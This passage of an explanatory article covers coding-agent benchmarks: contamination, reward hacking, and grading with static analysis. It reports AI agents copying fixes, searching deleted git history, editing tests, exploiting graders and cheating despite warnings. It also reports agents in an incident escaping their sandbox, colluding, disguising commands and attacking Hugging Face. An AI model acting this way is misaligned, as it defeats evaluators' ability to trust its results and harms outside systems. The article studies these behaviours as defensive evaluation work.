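2. It questions a target model for 15 turns. It can vary the system instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model assesses how much new, task-specific information the target has revealed and rates the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 adapts its next question to what has worked so far.
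4. In strong cases, another judge checks that GPT-5 didn't give too much away.
5. People review the strong cases chosen for publication.

The probe tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It found strong contamination in all three, but some of the published examples are better evidence than others.

Gemini's output is the clearest example. Given only a task ID, the model produced the fix for a bug in how Django validates usernames, including the new pattern and the line numbers of the change. It also closely reproduced the issue's text.

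GPT-5.2 received part of the issue's title, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the new condition word for word. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but the model seems to have remembered the condition and not where it went. It put the condition too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name. On a site where people log in with an email address, that version could reject valid users.

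Claude Opus 4.5 recited four lines of code from the astronomy library astropy, along with the comment above them. The fix for the benchmark task deleted these lines, so any agent attempting the task can read them in the code it receives. The question had also already mentioned the behavior that the fix removed. The example shows that Claude was trained on astropy's code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude was trained on the fix.

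The probe can show that a model knows something about a task, but not how many points that knowledge adds to the score. When questioned, a model may recall a fix that it would have worked out anyway, or it may use a detail during a trial that didn't come up in 15 turns of questioning. OpenAI also didn't publish how many tasks were strongly contaminated for each model, so we can't use its results to compare the three.

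The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. These results were one reason for recommending that benchmark. Ganhotra points out that two months later, the announcement of GPT-5.5 included a note beside its SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization."

### How many points is it worth?

The clearest way to measure how much leaked answers raise a model's score is to train the same model with and without them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports this experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on six math and science benchmarks. Adding three copies of the test questions to the training data raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. Nobody outside the AI companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, and the result may not apply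 to agents that edit code.

Wu and colleagues tried to estimate the effect without access to the training data. To test whether a model had seen a project, they gave it the start of a distinctive piece of the project's code and checked whether it could supply the rest. Every commercial model they analyzed had apparently seen every project in SWE-bench Verified. They then counted a task as contaminated if its fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

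Without those tasks, the scores of the ten best submissions fell by 4 to 8 points. The best one solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks but 74.7% of the remaining 174. The remaining tasks were also harder, though. An engineer would need more than an hour for 15% of them, compared with 9% of the full set. If the best submission had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76.3% on the smaller set. Contamination could therefore account for only 1.6 points of the 4.1-point drop.

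The paper's headline figure, a drop of more than 20% on tasks that take one to four hours, is also uncertain. Only 25 such tasks remained for most of the agents, so a drop that size means solving two or three fewer than expected. The estimate could also be too low, since a model may have seen a fix in an older copy of the project even if the latest copy no longer contains it. A few points seems a reasonable guess for how much training on the answers raised the best 2025 agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The effect was much larger for the models of 2023, whose scores fell by up to 42.5% in relative terms.

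### Keeping the answers out

A *marker string* (often called a canary string) is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's authors put in its files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers do it, and it protects only the marked files. Django's release notes, for example, have no marker. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions can stay in the data after the exact questions are removed.

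Rewriting tasks is another option. *SWE Atlas* (2026) has experts write new instructions for old code changes, but the original changes are still public. To look for copying, it compares the agents' successful patches with the reference patches. Low similarity rules out simple recitation, but a model can benefit from exposure and still write its own code, as the `edit_only` case shows.

MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, along with their tests. One change only requires filenames to be lowercase. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares scores on the original and changed tasks, and reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder. Testing a model that had never seen DeepSWE would show whether they are, but the comparison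 doesn't include one.

Tasks newer than a model's training data avoid the problem for a while. SWE-rebench publishes results in dated rounds, so readers can compare a round's date with a model's training cutoff. New tasks soon lose this advantage, though. DeepSWE was in the news as a new benchmark in May 2026, and if the MaxxBench drops reflect familiarity, it was already becoming less useful by the fall.

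*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a new set of tasks from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In the late October scores, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. The new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter, so Gemini may be worse at handling larger tasks. Its drop is therefore not enough to show that it had memorized the old ones.

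VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. The article takes this as a sign that some models had been overperforming on "easier, potentially contaminated benchmarks", but a weak model would also score zero if the new tasks were just too hard for it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the general point that a newer benchmark has different tasks, so a lower score doesn't isolate the effect of memorization. It also warns that new tasks can have weak tests.

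Private tasks keep the answers off the internet. Specific Labs licensed code from businesses for the benchmark in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). The best agent, Claude Code with Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of the tasks, but there are only ten, so one unusual task can move the score by up to ten points.

### JetBrains' private code

A better test puts public and private tasks in one benchmark. JetBrains, which created the Kotlin programming language, did this in November 2026. According to *The Kotlin Benchmark*, 70 of the 100 tasks come from public GitHub projects and 30 from the company's private ones. Each agent attempts every task three times, with a limit of 30 minutes.

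JetBrains (2026) ranks Claude Code with Opus 5.5 first on the November 20 leaderboard, at 75.3%. The separate results for public and private tasks come from *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab. They fit the official totals exactly, and the public scores for the last two agents below are derived from those totals.

| Agent | All tasks | Public | Private | Gap in points |
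|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | 84.8% | 53.3% | 31 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | 86.2% | 44.4% | 42 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 13 |
| Antigravity CLI, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.7% | 63.8% | 60.0% | 4 |

The agents' ranking on the private tasks is the exact reverse of their ranking on the public ones. With only 30 private tasks, each private score could be off by as much as 18 points either way, so the scores don't establish that Gemini 3.8 Flash is the best agent for private code. But Fable's 42-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

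If the private tasks were just harder, all four agents should have scored much lower on them, but Gemini's score hardly dropped. Contamination is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, and Antipov reports that the JetBrains researchers also consider it possible. Programming language can't explain the gap, since both halves use Kotlin, but it would complicate any comparison of these private scores with results from SWE-bench Verified, where all the code is in Python.

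The two halves also differ in other ways. All of the private tasks are backend work (the server side of an application), compared with 20 of the 70 public ones. Agents had internet access on the private tasks but not on the public ones, where they could have looked up the fixes. Internet access should have made the private tasks easier, and it may have helped Gemini more than the others.

Familiarity with a project is also different from having seen the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models identified the right file paths up to 76% of the time for benchmark projects and up to 53% for other projects. Familiarity with a public code library makes a model more useful to people who work on that library, even if the model has never seen the fix. The model would lose this advantage on private code, so its score would drop there even if no answers had leaked.

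JetBrains could compare scores on the 20 public backend tasks with scores on the 30 private ones, under the same network rules. It could then run models whose training data ends before the public fixes appeared. If those models show the same gap, the private tasks are harder or less familiar. If the gap appears only in models trained after the fixes came out, exposure to the fixes is the more likely cause.

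The most convincing test would be to publish a random half of the private tasks with their solutions, then test the next generation of models on both halves. The halves should be about equally hard, so if the new models improve more on the published half, the extra gain would measure how much exposure raises scores. Thirty tasks are too few for this, and the published half could no longer be used as a private test.

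## Agents that pass without solving the task

An agent that never saw a benchmark's answers in training may still find them during the trial, or pass without any answer at all. Reward hacking during a trial takes three main forms:

- The agent finds a finished solution, on the web or in the project's history, and copies it.
- The agent fits its code to the tests, so that the code passes but doesn't do what the task describes.
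- The agent interferes with the grader, for instance by editing the tests or changing how they report their results.

Copying an existing fix seems to be the most common way for agents to pass public coding benchmarks without solving the task, because the tasks come from bugs that someone has already fixed. Interference with the grader appears less often in audits of real trials, but it can raise a score to 100%.

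### Copying the published fix

The fix for a benchmark task is usually on GitHub, where an agent with web access can find it. It may also be in the agent's own copy of the project. When a benchmark's builders roll a project back to the version before a fix, the version-control program git keeps the later versions until someone deletes them.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own coding model, measured the effect in June 2026. As Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max working on SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which trials had passed. It judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of successful trials. Across all transcripts, Opus found the fix on the web in 57% and in the git history in 9%.

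Cursor then removed the history, blocked web access except to sites that supply software packages, and reran the benchmark. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
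| Opus 4.8 Max | Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (very high effort) | Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus was able to solve at least half of the tasks it had passed by copying. It passed about 400 of the 731 tasks that way, which leaves about 330 others. In the restricted run it solved about 534 tasks. Even if those included all 330, the other 200 or so must have been tasks it had copied before. The 14-point drop is therefore a better estimate than the 63% figure of how much copying raised its score.

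Some of that drop could come from losing ordinary uses of the web, such as reading documentation, but probably not much, since Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks. The size of the effect also depends on the setup. Cursor used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench removed later versions from the git history, and agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

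Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, because its model Composer 2.5 competes with Claude and the post recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. However, Composer 2.5 lost more points on SWE-Bench Pro than any other model in the study, so the post does little to promote it.

Copying also distorts comparisons between models. With open access, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, but by only 6.0 under the restrictions. More than half of the apparent progress between the two versions seems to have come from looking up fixes.

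*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro from three Chinese research institutions, closes four channels for reward hacking, and one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) mention that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, announced with a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the git history.

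### Searching where there is nothing to find

Agents still look for the answer after it has been removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave agents 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui deleted all later versions from the git history, blocked the network and gave the agents read-only access to files. Each model attempted each task three times.

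Gui sorts the attempts to find an answer into three levels of severity:

1. The agent looks for later versions of the project with ordinary git commands, or tries to download them.
2. It searches git's internal storage for deleted versions.
3. It searches the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests.

At least one of the eight main models made an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks, but the models differed a lot. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made an attempt on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code only looked up installed packages on one task, which Gui considers normal because the task was to fix a build failure.

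These counts are probably too high. Listing the system's installed libraries falls into the most severe category, but an engineer might do this to find out what the code can use. Gui excuses it on the build task but counts it on the others. Searching git's internal storage for deleted versions is much harder to explain as ordinary work.

Gui calls the behavior a "learned shortcut" that models pick up when their training environments leak answers. The experiment only observes models after training, so it can't test this, but two developers have described something similar in their own training. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that a model at the AI company Poolside improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%, over one weekend of training. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, so the team suspected a hack and found that the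 tasks still contained the later git history. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of its models increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code during training, and that the training reinforced this.

Gui also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. It did nothing suspicious apart from the package lookups on the build task. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but the same model copied most of its fixes in Cursor's study. Perhaps it uses answers that turn up in a web search but doesn't dig through git's storage for them. A low rate of cheating in one environment is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

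### When the tests contradict the task

An agent that can see the tests may write code only to pass them, and this is often hard to tell from an honest misunderstanding of the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the ambiguity by using a language model to alter the tests of existing benchmarks so that no correct solution can pass. In one version, a test's expected result is changed to a wrong one, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, the tests require the same call to return both results.

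For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the reference patch or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so an agent that complied would score zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with a wrong value. The agents used four methods:

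- They edited the tests.
- They wrote special code for the exact inputs in the tests.
- They made a function count its calls, so that it could give different answers to the same question.
- They redefined what "equal" means, so that a wrong value would match.

Editing the tests, which interferes with the grader, made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four cheating methods.

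The 76% figure does not apply to ordinary SWE-bench scores, because SWE-bench hides its tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. The figure also comes from 2025 models. The result matters more for everyday programming, where agents can usually see the tests, and for benchmarks that have visible tests and broken tasks.

Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, whereas Gui found more on harder tasks. Both findings may hold. In Gui's study, agents usually began looking for the fix after an honest attempt had stalled. An agent in ImpossibleBench may fully understand an easy task and be blocked only by the faulty test.

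On ordinary tasks, evaluators can look for the same problem with a second set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) lets agents see tests that check each feature separately but holds back tests that combine the features as a user would. An agent that scores much higher on the visible tests may have written its code to pass those tests, or it may have made an honest mistake, since getting features to work together is harder.

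*EvilGenie* (2025) compares extra tests, LLM judges, and checks for edited test files as ways to detect hacks. It finds that the best method depends on whether the goal is to correct a score or to find every hack.

### Interfering with the grader

NIST reports that in January 2025 METR saw models trying to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, often successfully. How often models reward hack varies enormously with the task. METR found reward hacking of any kind in 0.7% of runs on a general set of software tasks and in over 30% on a set of AI research tasks, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026).

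Wang, Li and colleagues examined how far an agent could raise its score if it tried. They built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent attacks a benchmark in three steps:

1. It reads the benchmark's code and maps how the grader works and where the agent's output enters it.
2. It looks for eight known kinds of flaw, partly with static analysis.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official program and keeps improving it to get the highest score without solving any tasks.

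The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal trial. The eight kinds of flaw come from past cases of reward hacking. The researchers turned these flaws into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build benchmarks. The table paraphrases one question for each flaw.

| Flaw | How it affects the grade | A question from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can change the environment in which the grader runs | Does the grader run outside the agent's container? |
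| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can read the reference solution | Are all answers absent from the agent's files? |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs the agent's answer as a program | Does the grader treat the answer only as data? |
| LLM-judge prompt injection | The answer contains instructions to the judge | Does the judge's prompt clearly mark off the agent's text? |
| Weak string matching | A long answer passes because the right word is somewhere in it | Do short answers need an exact or near-exact match? |
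| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader gives credit without completing its check | Does an agent that returns nothing score zero? |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader reads results that the agent could have written | Does the harness check its grading scripts for changes? |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | Does each task grant only the access it requires? |

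In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues reported BenchJack's results on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, its exploit worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, adding nine lines to the agent's patch made every test report a pass.

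BenchJack listed 219 flaws, but the count is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to exploit. Most of the flaws affect either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task can undermine the whole benchmark.

The audit proves that someone could get these scores without doing the work, but not that any model on a leaderboard did. BenchJack read the grading code and had the explicit goal of raising the score, while an ordinary agent has a task to do and usually can't see the grader. Checking whether a published score is genuine requires reading the transcripts behind it. Such tampering seems to have been rare in the SWE-bench Verified logs that Hamin and Edelman checked, though newer models may do it more.

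The researchers also had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack on it again. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones. Only four of the benchmarks became much less vulnerable after one round of repairs.

Three rounds of repairs on those four benchmarks brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because the agent and the grader were too closely connected for a patch to separate them. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and an evaluator would still need to check that the repaired grader accepts correct work.

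### Closing off the grader and the web

Protecting the grader from a coding agent is difficult because the tests have to run the agent's code. Moving the patch to a fresh container doesn't help if the patch can change how the tests report their results. The harness also has to remove unexpected files from the patch and determine the results somewhere the submitted code can't reach.

Hardening the environment reduced exploits by 87.7% in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, a separate study cited by Kouremetis and colleagues. Hiding the tests also reduced exploits in ImpossibleBench, but it lowered the agents' scores on the unaltered tasks because the agents lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write code tailored to particular test inputs.

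Cursor's experiment shows that evaluators can address copied fixes by blocking the web and deleting later git history. But programmers normally use the web and read a project's history, so the resulting score measures the agent under unusual conditions. Jain recommends that evaluators decide which ability to measure and disclose what access the agent had.

A block on internet access can also fail without anyone noticing. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for OpenAI, meant to keep its evaluations offline, but a configuration error let the models reach the internet. Evaluators should therefore test the block from inside the environment before a run.

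### Reading the transcripts

An evaluator can also look for cheating after the trial. Kouremetis and colleagues used an LLM judge to read every transcript. They then searched the transcripts for suspicious commands and phrases, because the judge tended to miss evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages. When the judge and the search disagreed, the judge reviewed the case again, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

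Every pass on ImpossibleBench is known to be a hack, so the benchmark can measure how much a judge misses. Claude models acting as judges detected 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one trial, the task was to make Django stop using outdated database settings, but the altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and described it as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation.

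Cursor's 63% figure also depends on a model's reading of the transcripts. The drop in the restricted run confirms that copying mattered, but not the exact percentage.

If a model cheats often, its score means very little unless readers know how the evaluator counted the cheating. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher value.

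### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues, who work at the security company Dreadnode, tested whether a warning is enough. In July 2026 they reported results for 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a piece of text called a flag. Each model attempted each task once under three conditions:

- no instruction about cheating
- a standard instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately and not look up the flag or solution
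- a severe instruction that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

The pass rates for the two warnings in this table follow from the paper's counts:

| Instruction | Tasks on which agents tried to cheat | All passes | Passes with no sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

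Without a warning, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. The paper attributes the whole 15-point gap between the scores of 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, but it counts a pass as cheated if the agent searched for a solution at any point, even if the search found nothing useful.

Under the severe instruction, most of the cheating stopped and the pass rate fell by only 5 points. With no warning, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 11 of them with signs of cheating. With the standard warning, it passed 20, none with signs of cheating. As in Cursor's study, the agents could solve many of the tasks they had cheated on, so the true inflation of the pass rate is probably closer to 5 points.

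The 33.0% also needs careful interpretation, because the agents had search tools and nobody had told them not to look for solutions. Seven cases under the severe instruction are better evidence of disobedience, because in each the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

Under the severe instruction, web searches fell from 161 cases to 25, but cases of agents looking for flags or grading files on their own machine rose from 15 to 20. With one run per task, that small rise could be chance. A shorter version of the study by Kouremetis reports that the warnings backfired on four models. The full paper treats those increases as noise, which seems right because the researchers estimate that a model's result can change by about four tasks between runs.

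Warnings may be less effective for coding. In ImpossibleBench, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from about 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench versions. Letting agents report a faulty task and end the trial helped more. It reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Warnings are easy to add, so there is little reason to leave them out, but they can't replace a secure environment.

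### Agents that recognize a test

Agents sometimes realize they are being evaluated. In one trial Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq. The machine's copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and began looking for the fix. In one of Gui's transcripts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned, "It's a benchmark setup" and searched git's storage for the answer.

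An agent can also recognize a test but misunderstand it, and blocking web access doesn't solve this problem. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo Research's tests for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, the model was completely wrong about what the test measured. Scores from such trials could be too high or too low, and they may not predict how the model behaves when it thinks the work is real.

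### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to get a flag.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used in the required way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198.

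Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the grader would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader.

OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. METR's explanation fits the attack better because the agents could already produce the flags, though the search for solutions had first led them to outside systems. METR's team had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report.

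The incident exposed weaknesses in each of the usual defenses. The agents got out through a service that let them install software packages, and Cursor's restricted setup also makes an exception for packages. OpenAI had systems for monitoring agents' reasoning but wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of those METR examined, though only on a small scale.

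The agents were also working without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold made attempts to compromise the infrastructure over 100 times less frequent. The evaluation is therefore better evidence of what the model might do without safeguards than of how often it would attempt this in ChatGPT.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tool-use evaluations of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would have been simpler, but a better model may be able to solve some of them, and a capability evaluation needs hard tasks. Letting agents report a task as impossible would keep those tasks in the benchmark, but agents could then give up on hard tasks they might have solved.

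## Grading code with static analysis

A patch can pass every hidden test and still contain a security hole that no test checks for, or a function so tangled that it is hard to edit. Static analysis can sometimes find both problems. It takes little compute and works on code that has no tests. But an analyzer has to predict what code will do from its text alone, and it is often wrong.

The analyzer first parses the code into a tree. For `total = price * 2`, the top of the tree is an assignment, with `total` on one branch and the multiplication of `price` by 2 on the other. Three kinds of tool then work on the tree:

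- A *linter* looks for patterns that break a style rule or suggest a mistake, such as a variable that the code never uses.
- A *type checker* works out what type of value each expression has, such as text or a number, and tests whether the value fits where the code uses it.
- A *security scanner* traces untrusted input, such as text from a web form, to see whether it can reach a dangerous operation. Many scanners also match simple patterns, as linters do.

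Anthropic's login example runs one Python tool of each kind: ruff, mypy and bandit.

### One query, three tools

This function looks up an email address by the name that a visitor enters on a web page:

```python
import os
import sqlite3
from flask import request

def find_email(db: sqlite3.Connection) -> str:
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = f"SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
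    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

If the visitor enters `Ann`, the database looks for Ann. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor instead enters `' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest makes the condition true for every user, so the page returns every email address.

| Tool | What it reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Linter | The code imports `os` but never uses it | The wrong return type and the injection |
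| Type checker | The function promises text but returns a list | The injection, because `name` and `query` are both text, as they should be |
| Security scanner | Text from a web request reaches a database command | The unused import and the wrong return type |

The first warning is harmless, the second probably means that other code will break, and the third needs fixing immediately. A grader that only counts warnings would treat all three alike.

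All three tools miss a fourth problem, which is that the function never checks whether the visitor is allowed to look up other people's addresses. That may be fine in a staff directory but a serious leak in a shop, and nothing in the code shows which one it was written for.

### Missed bugs and false alarms

The scanner could also be wrong about the injection. If `name` passed through a library the scanner has no information about, the scanner might stop tracking the value and report nothing. If earlier code rejected any name containing a quotation mark, this attack would be impossible, but the scanner might still warn about it.

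Better engineering can reduce missed bugs and false alarms but can't eliminate both. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and then sends the unsafe query. The query is dangerous only if the calculation finishes. An analyzer that was always right could therefore decide, for any program, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. So an analyzer that always gives a verdict must sometimes miss a bug or raise a false alarm. *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (Rasheed, 2026) describes the usual compromise, a *sound* analysis, which reports every bug of the kind it covers but is less precise.

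*Precision* is the share of warnings that point to a real problem. *Recall* is the share of real problems that the tool warns about. Recall can be very low. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, on code that GitHub Copilot wrote. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while human reviewers found it in 73.84%. Even if every CodeQL finding was correct, its recall was at most 25%.

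A single static analysis rule can both miss insecure code and flag secure code. Before a website redirects a visitor, it should check that the new address belongs to a trusted site. Searching the address for "example.com" isn't enough, because `evil.com/example.com` also contains that text. CodeQL has a rule that looks for a few weak ways of doing this check. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *CWEval* that the rule caught two insecure versions, missed two others written slightly differently, and flagged a secure one.

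### Turning warnings into a score

Evaluators commonly reduce an analyzer's output to one of four numbers.

*Warning density* is the number of warnings per thousand lines of code. It allows comparisons between large and small projects, but it means little for a short patch. The query function has three warnings in seven lines of code, or 429 per thousand.

*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through a function. To calculate it, draw the function as a flow chart with *N* boxes and *E* arrows:

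complexity = *E* − *N* + 2

A single if/else has four boxes (the condition, the two branches and the end) and four arrows, so its complexity is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. A quicker way is to count the decisions and add one. A function that loops over orders, skips the canceled ones and discounts the large ones contains three decisions, so its complexity is 4. The query function contains none, so it gets the best possible score, 1, even though it exposes every email address.

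*Duplication* is the share of lines that repeat code found elsewhere in the project.

A *severity-weighted total* counts serious warnings more heavily than minor ones, and the choice of weights can change which agent scores better. Suppose one agent's patch has one serious warning and another's has twelve minor ones. If each minor warning counts for 1 point, the second patch scores worse when a serious warning counts for 10 points, but the first scores worse when it counts for 15.

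*Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) cites evidence that programs with more accumulated warnings tend to have more problems when they run. But a correlation across programs is weak support for judging a single patch by its warning count.

### Scans of agents' merged code

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) applied such scores to 1,210 merged bug fixes that five coding agents wrote for Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a widely used analyzer, on the project before and after each fix and counted only the new warnings.

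Differences in patch size explained most of the apparent gap in quality between the agents. Cursor's 40 fixes added 331 warnings, while Devin's 100 fixes added 99, but a single Cursor fix accounted for 233 of the 331. Once the researchers divided the warnings by the number of lines changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant.

Only 190 of the 1,210 agent fixes (16%) added any warning, yet the authors conclude that agents' fixes frequently introduce quality problems. Of the 1,190 new warnings, 89% concerned maintainability. SonarQube rated half of these "critical", although the most common one was for repeating a piece of text instead of giving it a name. The study had no comparison group of human fixes, so it can't show whether agents are worse than people.

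It does offer an indirect comparison with human reviewers. The projects had accepted all of these fixes, yet SonarQube reported 48 bugs in them. In 23 cases, it reported a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which crashes a Python program when that line runs. The researchers didn't check the warnings by hand, so some could be false alarms. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), an older study of software projects written by people, also found that analyzers caught defects that reviews and tests had missed. But in the CodeQL comparison, people found far more than the tool did. Human reviewers and analyzers seem to catch different things, and these results don't justify replacing either with the other.

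Analyzers are especially weak at checking rules specific to one project. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) planted 31 defects in code changes for ten open-source projects. Most broke a local rule, for example that code handling stored data must not depend on code for web pages. Nine free tools with standard settings together found only eight of the 31, and Rust's build tools found six of those. CodeAssure, a commercial checker, found all 31, but Wynter works for the company that makes it and had configured it to check the types of rule the defects broke. The result shows the value of writing down a project's rules, not that CodeAssure is a better analyzer.

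### Attacking the code instead

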